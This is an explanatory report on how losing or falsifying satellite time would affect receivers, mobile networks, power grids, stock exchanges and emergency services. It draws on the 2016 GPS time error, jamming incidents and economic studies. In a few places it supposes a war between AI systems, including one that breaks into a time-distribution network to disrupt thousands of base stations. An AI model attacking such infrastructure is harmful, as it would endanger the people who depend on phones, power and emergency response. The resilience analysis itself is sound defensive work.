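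The first satellite began sending the bad data at 23:26 UTC on 25 January, and the last one stopped at 13:11 the next day, nearly 14 hours later. Controllers normally send new data to each satellite about once a day, so the error spread gradually, reaching 15 of the 30 satellites. The control system raised no alarm, and the operators found out from users. The US Air Force confirmed the problem more than eight hours after it began. The engineers then sent corrections to all 15 satellites in about an hour and a half.

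The error did not affect positions, because receivers calculate them with GPS's own time, which was correct. The BBC's *UK radio disturbance caused by satellite network bug* wrongly reported that some positions would have been off by nearly 4 km, the distance light travels in 13 microseconds.

### Why some clocks followed the error and others did not

Kovach and colleagues confirmed that at least one satellite in view from any location was always sending good data. A receiver's time therefore depended on which satellite's correction it used and whether it checked that correction's date. The bad data were valid only for six days in May 2014, so any receiver that followed the official specification should have rejected them.

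Of the roughly 80 timing receivers NIST could examine after the GPS time error of January 2016, only about ten showed no effect. Yao, Lombardi and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks*, put the number of clocks with the wrong time at "many thousands". A receiver can catch outdated data by checking its date, but to catch other errors it has to compare the signal with other satellites or an independent clock.

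When satellite time is wrong, an alarm can lead people to suspect the wrong clock. At Finland's Metsähovi observatory, three of four GPS receivers jumped by 13 microseconds, at different times over about 12 hours. Mujunen, Aatrokoski and colleagues (2016) report in *GPS Time Disruptions on 26-Jan-2016* that the observatory's alarm system treated GPS as always right, so it indicated a fault in the atomic clock, which was in fact correct.

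The outcome depended mostly on backups. Chronos Technology's *GPS Anomaly Event* covers the British company's customers one by one. Some of the customers' equipment stopped using GPS once the error had lasted more than 100 seconds. It then had no GPS time rather than the wrong time, which is easier to deal with if there is another source to switch to. The table also covers digital radio, drawing on the BBC and Mujunen and colleagues, and power grids, drawing on Dagle.

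| Network | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| British fixed-line phone network | Nearly 2,000 alarms and other messages; some sites in holdover | Those sites had no backup source |
| Global fixed-line network | Nearly 2,500 alarms; about 40 units in holdover | No backup source, but rubidium clocks kept time |
| British transport communications | Local switches ran on their own clocks | They rejected the time from the GPS units, which showed no alarm |
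| British mobile network | No harm | Backup sources and rubidium clocks |
| BBC digital radio | Some listeners lost reception | Neighbouring transmitters went out of step and interfered with each other |
| Power grids | Alarms only | The error was too small to affect operations |

The digital radio failure shows why clocks have to agree with one another. Neighbouring transmitters send the same programme on the same frequency, and a radio can combine their signals only if they arrive at almost the same time. Listeners would not have noticed the 13-microsecond error if every transmitter had shared it.

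None of the Chronos customers lost phone traffic. Chronos credits its support service and the equipment's backups, both of which it sells. It also says it knew of "more catastrophic" effects on networks it did not support, but it names none. The clean-up took longer than the fault. Alarms continued until the early hours of 28 January, about a day and a half after the satellites were back to normal.

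In the 2016 accident, users were the first to notice that GPS was sending false time. The same would probably happen if an AI system at war sent false time through the GPS control network, though controllers may have better monitoring now. Kovach and colleagues recommended better monitoring and automatic checks on data before upload.

### What jamming has done to clocks

Jamming usually cuts off satellite time rather than making it wrong, so clocks on the ground must keep time on their own, which is called holdover. In January 2007, two US Navy ships accidentally jammed GPS around San Diego for about two hours. Carroll and Montgomery report that calls about GPS failures began within 30 minutes. Telephone switches and mobile phones had problems, and a naval hospital's pagers stopped working. Lost time may not have caused all of these problems, because the ships were practising communications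 jamming and may have disrupted some radio links directly.

A longer disruption came in January 2022, when a US military transmitter near Denver accidentally blocked GPS for about 33 hours, with interference reaching about 90 km on the ground. Roskind's *DHS CISA GPS Programs* reports that phone companies noticed the interference, but all had strong backup timing and their service did not suffer. GPS World's *What happened to GPS in Denver?* reports that two radio systems did worse. One had no backup. The other broadcast the same signal from several towers, each with a rubidium clock, but the clocks drifted apart until the towers lost contact with the rest of the system. Two rubidium clocks whose rates differ by one part in 10¹⁰ would be 12 microseconds apart after 33 hours.

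*Global Positioning System (GPS) Interference*, a 2022 account by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that service degraded in several kinds of critical infrastructure, though many systems with backup timing had little or no trouble. It does not identify those affected, so the full effect on timing is not public.

In the Baltic region the interference is far more frequent. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) quotes a Lithuanian regulator who says that Russia had three spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad in early 2025 and 36 by May 2026. Russia denies interfering. In Gdańsk, on the Polish coast, a measuring station recorded disruption lasting several hours on up to 70% of days in May and June, according to GPS World's *Polish institute analysis finds drastic increase in GNSS interference, offers guidelines*. Phone maps stopped working there,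 and shared bikes and drones had problems.

Yet Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) says that satellite interference has not affected the operation of Finland's phone networks. Finnish rules require the networks to get their time from a reference clock in the country and to withstand at least two weeks of satellite disruption. To stay within 1.5 microseconds for two weeks on its own, a clock would need a frequency offset of no more than 1.2 parts in 10¹², which requires a caesium clock or one nearly as accurate.

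The National Land Survey of Finland's *GNSS jamming on the rise in Finland* says that interference also disrupts stock exchanges and telecommunications. Traficom is the better source on this, because it regulates the networks and collects reports of interference. Some phone users near the Russian border have dropped calls, and networks in Lithuania close to Kaliningrad have weaker service, but the cause is interference on the phone frequencies themselves, which better clocks would not fix.

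### Aircraft and ships

Aircraft suffer much more than clocks on the ground because they fly high enough to be in a jammer's direct line of sight. The distance to the horizon from a height h is

√(2Rh)

where R is the Earth's radius. It is about 360 km for an airliner at 10 km, and 20 km for an antenna 30 metres above the ground. Near Denver, the interference reached aircraft more than 400 km away. One crew abandoned a landing when the autopilot failed 200 to 300 feet above the ground, and another aircraft's collision-avoidance system gave a sudden order to level off. Nobody was hurt.

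Traficom's *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* (2024), which the agency has since updated, records 1,704 aviation reports of GPS interference in 2025 and 940 in the first four months of 2026. Ships made 231 reports in 2025, all from the Gulf of Finland. Traficom received only five reports from users on land in 2024, and it traced all five to causes other than radio interference.

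Heavy interference returned around Stockholm, Helsinki and Tallinn from 21 to 23 November 2026. InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026) reports that Sweden's transport agency saw no sign of a natural cause but would not blame a foreign state without evidence. According to Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026), a Danish naval officer suspected Russia, while an analyst thought the jamming near Stockholm came from a ship. Interference also forced a Finnair flight to break off its approach to Kuopio that month, though the plane landed on time.

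Maps of interference usually rely on data from aircraft, so they are a poor guide to what happens to clocks on the ground. A large red area may include many phone masts that still receive a good signal. GPS World's *GNSS disruption at sea level* warns that aircraft data can also miss interference near the ground.

### Would a long global outage be worse?

A long global outage would probably affect clocks more than these incidents did. The Denver incident lasted about 33 hours, and another in Dallas later that year lasted 44, according to GPS World's *DHS report on Denver jamming*. Lombardi's rubidium clock could have stayed within a microsecond through either. In Caverly's study, American communications networks were expected to withstand a GPS loss of 8 or 16 hours but not one of several days. Jamming in the Baltic region is intermittent, so a receiver can correct its clock during each break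 and bring the error back close to zero.

A network in a city where GPS is jammed can also get time from somewhere else. In 2016, two of the British mobile networks that Chronos supported had backup time from another phone company. This works if the other company still has accurate time, but in a global outage its GPS receivers would fail too. Both networks would then drift unless the backup time originally came from a caesium clock or another source that did not depend on satellites.

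On the other hand, a jammer can block GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou together, while an attack on the GPS satellites or their control stations would leave the other three working. A receiver that can use all four might therefore be affected less by the loss of GPS than by a day of jamming in Gdańsk.

If all four systems failed, the errors would keep growing. Lombardi's rubidium clock would be wrong by about 10 microseconds after a month if it kept drifting at the rate of its first three days, and by about 70 microseconds at the faster rate that followed. The lower figure is close to the error that disrupted digital radio in 2016. Some clocks would run fast and others slow, so the clocks at two neighbouring stations could differ from each other by more than either differed from the correct time.

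## Would phone networks, power grids and markets fail without satellite time?

Mobile phone networks would be affected most if satellite time disappeared everywhere. Many would probably work almost normally for about two days and then get much worse. Power grids would keep supplying electricity, although engineers would find faults more slowly, and large stock exchanges could go on trading for at least a month. No such outage has happened, so these forecasts come from expert interviews and what engineers know about clocks. They assume that nobody is attacking the networks, grids and exchanges themselves.

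### Why neighbouring phone masts must agree on the time

A base station is the radio equipment, usually on a mast or a roof, that connects phones to the network. Some base stations send on one frequency and receive on another (FDD). Others send and receive on the same frequency in alternating time slots (TDD). Much of 5G uses TDD.

Neighbouring base stations that share a frequency have to switch between sending and receiving at the same time. A station whose clock is slow will still be sending when its neighbour starts to receive. A phone transmits with well under a watt, while a large base station may use a hundred watts or more and often has a clear line of sight to its neighbour, so the late signal drowns out the phones.

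A short silent gap between the slots absorbs small timing errors. In 5G, the timing of nearby antennas may differ by at most 3 microseconds, according to Danielson's *Operational Challenges to Telecom and Broadcast Networks in Their GNSS Usage*. Comparing every pair of antennas would be impractical, so operators keep each one within 1.5 microseconds of UTC, which ensures that no two differ by more than 3. The equipment maker Cisco (2025) gives the same rule. For 4G networks with time slots, Lombardi lists looser limits of 10 microseconds for stations that cover a wide area and 3 for small ones in homes.

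Phone stations that send and receive on separate frequencies mainly need accurate frequency rather than accurate time. In the older GSM and CDMA standards, the radio frequency must be accurate to within 5 parts in 10⁸, and 4G has a similar limit for large stations. A good quartz oscillator that ages by one part in 10¹⁰ a day would take 500 days to drift that far. Basic calls through such stations might therefore keep working through a satellite outage of several months, but features that combine signals from several stations still need accurate time.

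As the clocks drift apart, people on the move notice first, because calls drop when a phone passes from one station to the next. Video loses frames, and data slows because phones can no longer combine signals from two stations. Someone who stays in one place may keep a poor connection for longer. *Why Time May Not Be on Your Side*, from the American telecoms standards body ATIS, adds that the network would locate phones less accurately, which matters for emergency calls.

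Rival operators' stations can also interfere with each other, even when they use different frequencies. Danielson warns that engineers may struggle to recognise bad timing as the cause, because other faults produce similar symptoms.

### How long would mobile service last?

The usual backup is an oscillator inside the base station, and operators tend to buy cheap ones because they need so many. For the research institute RTI, O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, studied a 30-day outage in the US. They reproduce estimates that Curry made in 2010:

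| Clock in the base station | Separate frequencies (FDD) | Time slots (TDD) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic heated quartz | May get worse within 3 hours, fails within 3 days | May get worse within 3 minutes, fails within 3 hours |
| Good heated quartz | May get worse within 3 days, fails within 3 weeks | May get worse within 3 hours, fails within 3 days |
| Basic rubidium | May get worse within 3 weeks, fails within 3 months | May get worse within 3 hours, fails within 3 days |

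The estimate for rubidium with time slots looks pessimistic, since Lombardi's rubidium clock was still within a microsecond after three days.

O'Connor and colleagues interviewed 21 telecoms specialists, seven of whom were willing to forecast a whole month. The researchers turned each forecast into a curve and averaged the curves. They published the result as lost revenue per day, out of a normal $552 million. Dividing one by the other gives the share of normal service that would remain:

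| Day of the outage | Average forecast | One standard deviation either side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 80 to 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 74 to 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 27 to 93% |
| 7 | 53% | 25 to 82% |
| 14 | 38% | 10 to 65% |
| 30 | 22% | 0 to 47% |

One specialist expected complete failure after about two weeks. Several others thought some service, probably just calls and texts, would survive the month.

These percentages are educated guesses. Nobody then working for a network operator agreed to an interview, and most of the specialists came from companies that develop and sell timing equipment, so they had a commercial reason to take an outage seriously. They were also thinking of 4G networks that mostly used separate frequencies. A 5G network could have problems within hours if it used time slots and every station relied on its own satellite receiver and a basic quartz clock.

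### Time delivered by cable

Since 2019 some operators have become less exposed, because they send time to their base stations through the network. The usual method is the Precision Time Protocol. A central clock sends a message at time t₁, and the base station receives it at t₂ by its own clock. The station sends a reply at t₃, which arrives at t₄ by the central clock. If both journeys take equally long, the station's clock is wrong by

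error = ((t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)) / 2

If messages take longer to travel in one direction than the other, half of the difference becomes an error in the station's clock. To keep that error below 1.5 microseconds, the two travel times must differ by less than 3 microseconds, which is how long light takes to travel about 600 metres through fibre. Ordinary network switches can delay a message by more than that.

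Operators can avoid this problem with switches that measure and correct for their own delays. Cisco says that a time signal can then pass through 10 to 15 of these switches with an error of tens of nanoseconds. Danielson objects that fitting such equipment everywhere is expensive, and that a single incompatible device can spoil the result. His company, Net Insight, sells a different method, but the objection is reasonable for a network built over decades from many suppliers' equipment.

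The central clock still needs a source of time. In 2019 this was normally GPS, so O'Connor and colleagues did not count network time as a real alternative. Newer designs combine satellite receivers with caesium clocks at a few well-protected sites. Microchip, which sells such a system, says the system can pass on the time to within 0.1 microseconds. The ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, says its standards allow the best central clocks to hold their very high accuracy for several days without satellites, and that a future version may extend this to 80 days.

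Base stations could keep working for longer, because they need much less accuracy. A caesium clock with a frequency offset of one part in 10¹³ takes nearly six months to drift by 1.5 microseconds. Neighbouring stations that follow the same central clock also stay in step with each other even when that clock is wrong. Problems would then appear mainly where one operator's network meets another's.

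Depending on its equipment, a 5G network without satellite time might fail within a day or run for a month with hardly any disruption. It is unclear how many networks are well equipped. RNT Foundation's *Timing is everything* (2025) says only that some companies have begun to supply time to some of their base stations by fibre.

Central clocks also create a new weakness, because an AI system that broke into the network distributing the time might be able to disrupt thousands of base stations even while the satellites worked normally. This is an inference from the design. Operators can limit the danger by comparing several independent clocks.

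### What power grids measure with satellite time

Power stations do not need satellites to stay synchronized. The generators on a grid are linked electrically, so one that gets slightly ahead of the others has to deliver more power, which slows it down. Precise time is useful for monitoring this across a large area.

The voltage on an American power line rises and falls 60 times a second. At any moment, one end of a long line is at a slightly different point in this cycle from the other. The difference is an angle, δ, and the power flowing through the line is roughly

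power = (V₁V₂ / X) × sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends and X measures how strongly the line resists alternating current. Power rises with the angle up to 90 degrees. Beyond that, a larger angle means less power, and the two ends can fall out of step. A growing angle between distant parts of a grid is therefore an early warning of trouble.

To find the angle, engineers must measure both ends at the same instant. They use phasor measurement units (PMUs), which record the size and angle of the voltage and current 30 to 120 times a second and stamp each reading with the time. The older monitoring system, SCADA, collects readings only every few seconds and does not synchronize them precisely. North America had about 1,800 PMUs by 2017.

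Each reading can be drawn as an arrow whose length is the size of the wave and whose direction is its angle. The industry standard allows the tip of the measured arrow to miss the true position by 1% of the arrow's length. If the length is correct, an error of 1% means that the arrow points 0.01 radians, or 0.573 degrees, in the wrong direction. A full cycle of 360 degrees takes 1/60 of a second, or 16,667 microseconds, so the clock must be wrong by

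16,667 × 0.573 / 360 ≈ 26.5 microseconds

On a 50 Hz grid, as in Europe, a clock error of about 32 microseconds would by itself reach the standard's error limit. Other sources also add error, so the standard recommends a clock at least ten times more accurate. Lombardi gives the usual target as 1 microsecond.

PMUs would remain useful for a while after their clocks missed the target. Robertson, Fodero and colleagues, engineers who write about timing for power companies, consider the measurements arguably useful even when the clock is wrong by 100 microseconds. That error shifts the angle by about 2 degrees, and a clock drifting at one part in 10¹⁰ would take more than 11 days to reach it.

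### Finding faults without accurate clocks

Locating a fault takes better timing. When lightning strikes a line, a pulse travels from the damaged spot towards both ends at nearly the speed of light. If the line has length L and the pulse arrives at times t₁ and t₂, the distance from the first end is

distance = (L + c(t₁ − t₂)) / 2

where c is the speed of the pulse. Each microsecond of disagreement between the clocks moves the answer by about 150 metres. Lombardi uses the example of towers 300 metres apart, so an error of a microsecond or two can send a repair crew to the wrong one. Two clocks drifting apart at one part in 10¹⁰ would put the fault about 1.3 km from its true position after a day, and about 9 km after a week. Crews would then have to search along the line.

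Recorders that log the order of events during a disturbance need much less accuracy. American rules require accuracy to within 2 milliseconds, and a modest quartz clock drifting at one part in 10⁹ stays within that for about 23 days. The grid can run without these records, but they help engineers understand a blackout and prevent the next one. After the North American blackout of August 2003, investigators had to put thousands of badly timed records in order by hand. In 2011, when more instruments were synchronised, engineers analysed a San Diego blackout in two hours.

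### Why most protection would still work

Protection relays detect faults on a power line and trip a circuit breaker to disconnect it. Many use distance protection, in which a relay at one end of the line divides the voltage by the current. A fault lowers the voltage and raises the current, so an unusually low result means the fault is nearby. This method needs no clock at the other end.

Faster schemes compare the current entering a line with the current leaving it. Robertson and colleagues say these can detect a fault in less than half a cycle, about 8 thousandths of a second. If a relay loses the accurate time this requires, it falls back to a slower method such as distance protection. Fodero works for a company that sells relays and clocks, but O'Connor and colleagues also found that most devices on the grid did not need synchronised time.

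Some newer substations are an exception. Their instruments turn the current into digital readings, and relays at both ends of a power line have to match readings from the same instant. These relays have traditionally depended on a satellite clock at each substation, according to Williams, Williams and Elshafi (2025), in *A Precise Timing Solution for IEC 61850-Compliant Digital Secondary System Applications*.

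False time would be more dangerous here than no time. If the clocks at the two ends disagree by Δt, a healthy line seems to lose a fraction of its current equal to

2 × sin(π × 60 × Δt)

If the clocks disagree by one millisecond, about 37% of the current seems to be missing, which could look like a fault. Clocks in holdover would normally take many days to drift that far apart, but a false satellite signal could move them much faster. Robertson and colleagues warn that a relay might then open a breaker and cut off customers for no reason.

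### Would blackouts become more likely?

All the electricity specialists whom O'Connor and colleagues interviewed expected little effect from a month without any satellite navigation system. None of them knew of PMUs being used to run the grid in real time, and utilities could go back to SCADA. O'Connor and colleagues estimate that PMUs prevent about 1.75% of ordinary outages and shorten the rest by about 1.5%, so losing them for 30 days would add about 1.6 million customer-hours without power, an average of less than 40 seconds for each of roughly 150 million American customers.

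A regional grid operator's estimate suggests that PMUs also reduce the frequency of blackouts like that of 2003 from once in 20 years to once in 30. Without them, the monthly risk would rise from about 0.28% to 0.42%. Losing satellite time would therefore make such a blackout somewhat more likely, but would not cause one by itself.

This finding applies to a grid otherwise running normally. If AI systems at war also attacked power stations or control centres, engineers would have many more outages to prevent and repair. With 50 times as many outages as usual, the same percentages would add over half an hour per customer instead of 40 seconds. The real effect would probably be larger, because the percentages come from ordinary storms and equipment failures, which crews can mostly deal with one at a time.

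Operators might also have to split a damaged grid into islands and later rejoin them. One specialist told O'Connor and colleagues that PMUs would help with this after a cyberattack. Engineers can still join two islands without satellites by comparing the voltages on each side of the breaker that connects them, but they would have a poorer view of the whole grid. PNNL's *When GPS Fails, What Keeps the Grid in Sync?*, a 2025 leaflet from an American government laboratory, lists restarting a grid after a total blackout among the tasks that rely on precise time. It warns that even a brief loss of GPS can delay recovery.

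The reassuring interviews are also dated. In 2019 the specialists expected the industry to start using precise time for control between 2024 and 2029, and that period has begun. Robertson and colleagues say that most of the advanced uses, apart from fault location, can already form part of systems that control the grid directly, and that engineers commonly provide a backup that does not need precise time. If a utility has such a backup and tests it, the 2019 conclusion should still hold. A utility that let its backup lapse could suddenly lose control, especially if it did not realise its clocks were wrong.

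### How accurate do markets' clocks have to be?

Stock exchanges use precise time to show who placed an order first. Suppose a small investor orders 100 shares, and a fraction of a second later a large fund orders a million. A dishonest trader who handled the large order first could push up the price the small investor pays. Regulators can detect this only if every step has an accurate time stamp.

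Lombardi compared the American and European rules as they stood in early 2020:

| Type of trade | US: maximum clock error | EU: maximum clock error |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency | 50 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds (100 microseconds) |
| Other automated | 50 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Manual | 1 second | 1 second |

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. It has made up at least half of American share trading since 2008. The European limit on clock error for this trading is 500 times stricter than the American one, but still far looser than the limit for a 5G mast.

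The American rule would be easy to meet without satellites. NIST sends out time over the internet, usually accurate to between 0.5 and 10 milliseconds, and its servers do not depend on GPS. High-frequency trading in Europe requires more accurate time, so exchanges there would need good clocks of their own. Lombardi's rubidium clock could drift by about 70 microseconds in a month, which would still be just inside the European limit.

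Some large exchanges also have protection against false GPS time. NIST supplies clocks to data centres near New York and Chicago and in London, Frankfurt and Tokyo. It compares each clock with the time at its own laboratory by measuring the same GPS signals in both places, so any error in GPS time cancels out. If the signals vanished, the clocks would keep running on their rubidium or caesium oscillators.

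### Could exchanges trade with the wrong time?

An exchange's computers can match buyers with sellers even if the time stamps are wrong. The law requires accurate time to protect investors, so Lombardi expects trading to continue without it, although fraud would be easier and its victims might never notice. O'Connor and colleagues interviewed 15 finance specialists, most of whom thought regulators would relax the rules rather than halt trading. All 15 considered the backup clocks good enough for 30 days. Most of them worked for exchanges and trading firms, so they knew the equipment well but had little reason to advertise its weaknesses.

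Some high-frequency trading programs automatically stop trading when they detect irregular time stamps. If many did so at once, other investors might get worse prices for a while. Smaller trading firms are the most exposed because some have a GPS receiver but no atomic clock. The specialists expected firms that dropped out to return within about a day.

Banks could have a slower and less visible problem. They run thousands of servers that time-stamp events, and an ordinary computer clock can drift by nearly a second a day. If the servers lost their common time reference, staff would struggle to work out the order of events across the bank. Every server could follow one chosen clock, even an inaccurate one, but O'Connor and colleagues note that this would be difficult for a bank with computers all over the world.

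Many organisations may not know that they depend on GPS. Lombardi describes a building where one antenna feeds ten time servers, each of which sets the clocks of 1,000 computers, so losing the antenna's signal affects 10,000 computers. In January 2020 he searched a public list of 191 active internet time servers. Of these, 185 got their time from GPS and the other six from phone networks that used GPS.

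### How one failure could cause another

Grids and markets both need communications, but they rely mainly on wired networks, which would cope much better than mobile ones. Suppose that two phone companies' central clocks run at slightly different rates, one fast by one part in 10¹¹ and the other slow by the same amount. On a traditional digital phone line between them, a small block of data is lost or repeated whenever the difference reaches 125 microseconds. This happens every

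0.000125 / (2 × 10⁻¹¹) = 6.25 million seconds

or about 72 days. Clocks ten times worse would cause one such slip a week. Most of the specialists who answered O'Connor and colleagues' questions about an outage expected the wired network to be largely unaffected.

Many power companies connect their substations and control centres with their own fibre networks, but their repair crews often use ordinary mobile phones. If satellite time disappeared, crews would take longer to find faults just as their phones became less reliable.

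Phone networks also depend on the grid. Many base stations have batteries that last only a few hours, so a long blackout would shut them down even if their clocks were accurate. RNT Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, expects failures caused by a loss of satellite time to spread through many kinds of infrastructure in this way. That seems unlikely while the electricity stays on, because the grid can run without mobile phones. It is much more plausible if an attack has already caused blackouts, because the loss of each network would slow repairs to the other.

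Exchanges have fibre links and backup generators, so they could probably stay open if the mobile network failed, but some of their customers could not reach them. Large investors still agree some trades by telephone, and many small investors trade on their phones.

The forecasts below are for a complete loss of satellite time with no other attack. The one-week and one-month forecasts for phones use the RTI averages, which apply to networks that don't receive accurate time by cable.

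| | Phone networks | Power grids | Large stock exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy required | 1.5 microseconds for 5G in time slots | 26 microseconds for PMUs (target 1); about 1 or better to locate faults | 50 milliseconds in the US; 100 microseconds for the fastest trading in the EU |
| What needs it | Switching between sending and receiving together | Comparing distant measurements and finding faults | Proving the order of trades |
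| Usual backup | Quartz oscillators, sometimes time by cable | SCADA and slower protection | Rubidium or caesium clocks |
| After one hour | Little change, except at the weakest 5G sites | Normal supply | Normal trading, though some small firms may pause |
| After one day | 4G nearly normal, 5G patchy where clocks are poor | Normal supply; some fault locations wrong by a kilometre or more | Normal trading, with most small firms back |
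| After one week | About half of normal service | Normal supply; slower repairs and less reliable PMU data | Normal trading |
| After one month | About a fifth of normal service; nearly normal with good central clocks | Slightly more and longer blackouts | Trading continues; some clocks may break the EU limit |

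## What would the loss of satellites cost people?

A complete loss of satellite navigation and timing would probably cost the US $1 billion to $10 billion a day and the UK about £1 billion a day. These figures are for a single failure in a country otherwise at peace. None of the studies behind them estimates deaths, and none covers a war between AI systems, in which people might also lose electricity, data centres and other kinds of satellite.

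### An American and a British estimate

The best-known American estimate is from O'Connor and colleagues, who assumed that all four global navigation systems would fail for 30 days. They put the loss at $30.3 billion in 2017 prices, with a range of $16 billion to $35 billion, or about $1 billion a day. The loss could reach $45.4 billion if the outage happened in April or May, because many American farmers plant then with GPS-guided machinery.

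In *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, a study for the British government, Flytkjær and Sabri (2023) estimated that a seven-day outage of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) would cost the UK £7.64 billion, an average of £1.09 billion a day. They estimated that a 24-hour outage would cost £1.42 billion.

| | US, 30 days | UK, 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | Not valued | £3.5 billion |
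| Driving, deliveries and phone maps | $7.0 billion | £1.7 billion |
| Ports, shipping, fishing and boating | $10.4 billion | £1.5 billion |
| Phone networks | $9.8 billion ($5.5 to $14.2 billion) | None |
| Electricity | $275 million ($212 to $338 million) | Not valued |
| Finance | Negligible | None |
| Surveying, mining, oil and gas | $2.8 billion | £0.5 billion (surveying only) |
| Farming | $15.1 billion, in planting season only | £0.2 billion |

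Both sets of figures rest on interviews and assumptions, because no such outage has happened. When the American study came out in 2019, no GPS outage had lasted a whole day, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*. O'Connor and colleagues advise treating their total as a rough order of magnitude.

### Why the British figure is so much higher

At 2021 exchange rates, the British loss is about $1.5 billion a day. Scaled up to the United States, that is about $7.5 billion a day based on population (five times Britain's) or about $11 billion based on the size of the economy (7.5 times Britain's). Both figures are many times the American estimate.

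Emergency services account for around half of the gap. O'Connor and colleagues looked at emergency services and avoided car crashes but could not put a value on either. Without emergency services, the scaled-up British figure falls to $4–6 billion a day. Leaving out roads as well reduces it to $2.4–3.6 billion. The British study counts delays to every motorist, including those who never use satellite navigation, because lost drivers slow everyone down.

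The emergency figure depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that 3% of emergency calls would go unanswered, because operators would need longer to find out where each caller was. Britain has about 33.1 million such calls a year, so in one week that makes

33.1 million × 7/365 × 3% ≈ 19,000 unanswered calls

Flytkjær and Sabri value the unanswered emergency calls at £1.46 billion, or about £77,000 each, the average value of preventing a road accident. This is probably too high, because many people would ring again and many emergency calls do not involve anyone in serious danger. If only one unanswered call in ten did that much harm, the total for the whole country would fall by £1.3 billion, or 17%.

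The second assumption is that ambulances would arrive four minutes later than usual, and police and fire crews two minutes later. Flytkjær and Sabri value each minute of delay at about £990, a figure they updated from a Swedish study of fire and rescue services.

American officials also put a high value on a minute. NextNav (2024), a company that wants to sell a backup for GPS, cites an estimate by the Federal Communications Commission that answering emergencies one minute faster could be worth $97 billion a year. If a delay costs as much as the same improvement gains, four minutes would cost

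4 × $97 billion / 365 ≈ $1.1 billion a day

which would by itself double the American estimate. So the British study may overprice unanswered calls, but leaving out emergency services altogether is a bigger error.

The two studies are closer on ports, where automatic cranes need satellite positions to move containers. The British loss is £187 million a day and the American one $224 million. One reason the US loss is not far larger is that the American estimate covers a month, and O'Connor and colleagues assume that ports would nearly stop at first and then gradually recover. The British estimate covers only the first week, when the disruption is worst.

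### Are the published figures too low?

Dana Goward, who heads the RNT Foundation, thinks the American figure is far too low. Goward (2022), in *The billion-dollar-a-day GPS mistake?*, points out that $1 billion is less than 1.7% of what the US economy produces in a day, which seems very little for a system that nearly all critical infrastructure uses. He compares it with the Texas power crisis of February 2021, which lasted a week, cost an estimated $195 billion and killed at least 57 people. (The state later raised its count to 246.)

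Goward is right that the figure leaves out accidents and deaths, but the percentage alone proves little, because most people could still do most of their work without GPS. The comparison with Texas is also weak, because the damage there came from losing electricity in freezing weather, and the grid would keep running without satellite time.

Parolini (2026), in *The Hidden Load-Bearer*, starts from the same crisis and puts the cost to the US at $10 billion to $20 billion a day, but gives no model linking the crisis to that figure. He also expects stock exchanges to suspend trading and cash machines to stop. But the finance specialists O'Connor and colleagues interviewed expected trading to continue, and Flytkjær and Sabri report that cash machines do not get their time from satellites.

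Goward's RNT Foundation separately objects to the American study's assumption that older systems such as Loran, a network of ground-based radio beacons, would have kept improving if GPS had never existed. This assumption lowers the estimated benefit of GPS. It matters less for an outage, because the US has switched Loran off and nobody could use it instead.

A report that the consultancy Brattle wrote for NextNav gives a higher American figure, $58.2 billion for 30 days. The report draws on existing studies, and its figure is probably O'Connor and colleagues' planting-season total in newer prices. Raising that total by 28%, roughly American inflation from 2017 to 2024, gives almost exactly the same number. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other opponents of NextNav's plan say the report overestimates the plan's benefits.

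A rough extrapolation to 2026 suggests that losing GPS would cost the US $4 billion to $10 billion a day. It doubles a 2021 range of $2 billion to $5 billion, between the American estimate and the scaled-up British one, because the economy now uses GPS more.

The doubling is the weakest step in this estimate. Between the 2017 and 2021 editions of the British study, the yearly benefit of satellite navigation doubled, but the daily cost of losing it rose by only about 6%. Backup clocks had improved, and more drivers navigated with smartphones, which can also find their position from Wi-Fi and phone masts. If American losses have grown as slowly, $2 billion to $5 billion a day is still a reasonable guess.

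Newer official work covers only parts of the question. Flytkjær's *Resilient Time Dissemination Market Study* (2024) deals with British users of precise time. Doma, Bor and Oughton say in *Assessing the Economic Impacts of Disruption to Global Positioning System (GPS) Services* (2025) that models of how losses depend on the length of an outage are still lacking.

### How much of the loss comes from timing?

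Lost timing accounts for about a third of the American total, with phone networks losing $9.8 billion and the power grid $0.3 billion. The other $20.2 billion comes from people and machines losing satellite positioning. In planting season, timing's share falls to 22% because tractors also need positioning.

Timing losses also arrive later than navigation losses, because navigation fails at once. Under the forecasts for phone networks given earlier, lost revenue would be about $39 million on the first day and $430 million on the thirtieth. The first week would account for only about $1.2 billion of the $9.8 billion. Most of the losses from a short outage would therefore come from navigation.

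This helps to explain why the British study records no loss for phone networks. Its 2017 edition had found that networks could survive five days, and the study assumed they could also survive seven. That may be slightly optimistic, since Flytkjær later found that the main British timing users could generally manage two to five days but not weeks. But the error would be small, because if British networks lost revenue at the American rate, a week would add about £0.2 billion to a total of £7.64 billion.

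These shares would depend on the kind of attack. If only six GPS satellites survived, most of the navigation losses would still occur but few of the timing losses would, because a clock in a fixed location needs only one satellite in view. An attack that corrupted only the time, as the accident of January 2016 did, would cause mainly timing losses.

### How people could be hurt or killed

None of these studies estimates how many people would die in a navigation outage, so any death toll is a guess, although how they would die is clearer.

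When someone in Britain calls an ambulance from a smartphone, the phone usually sends its position automatically, accurate to tens of metres. Without satellites, the operator may have only the location of the phone mast, which can be thousands of metres from the caller. A caller who is lost, very young or barely conscious may be unable to say where they are. The dispatcher also cannot see which ambulance is nearest, and the crew has to find the address without satellite navigation. For someone whose heart has stopped, each minute without treatment cuts the chance of survival by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points.

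Emergency crews might also have trouble talking to each other. British police, fire and ambulance services use a digital radio standard called TETRA, which gets its time from satellites. Flytkjær and Sabri list the cost of losing it as "unknown", so their estimate for emergency services could be much too low if the network failed.

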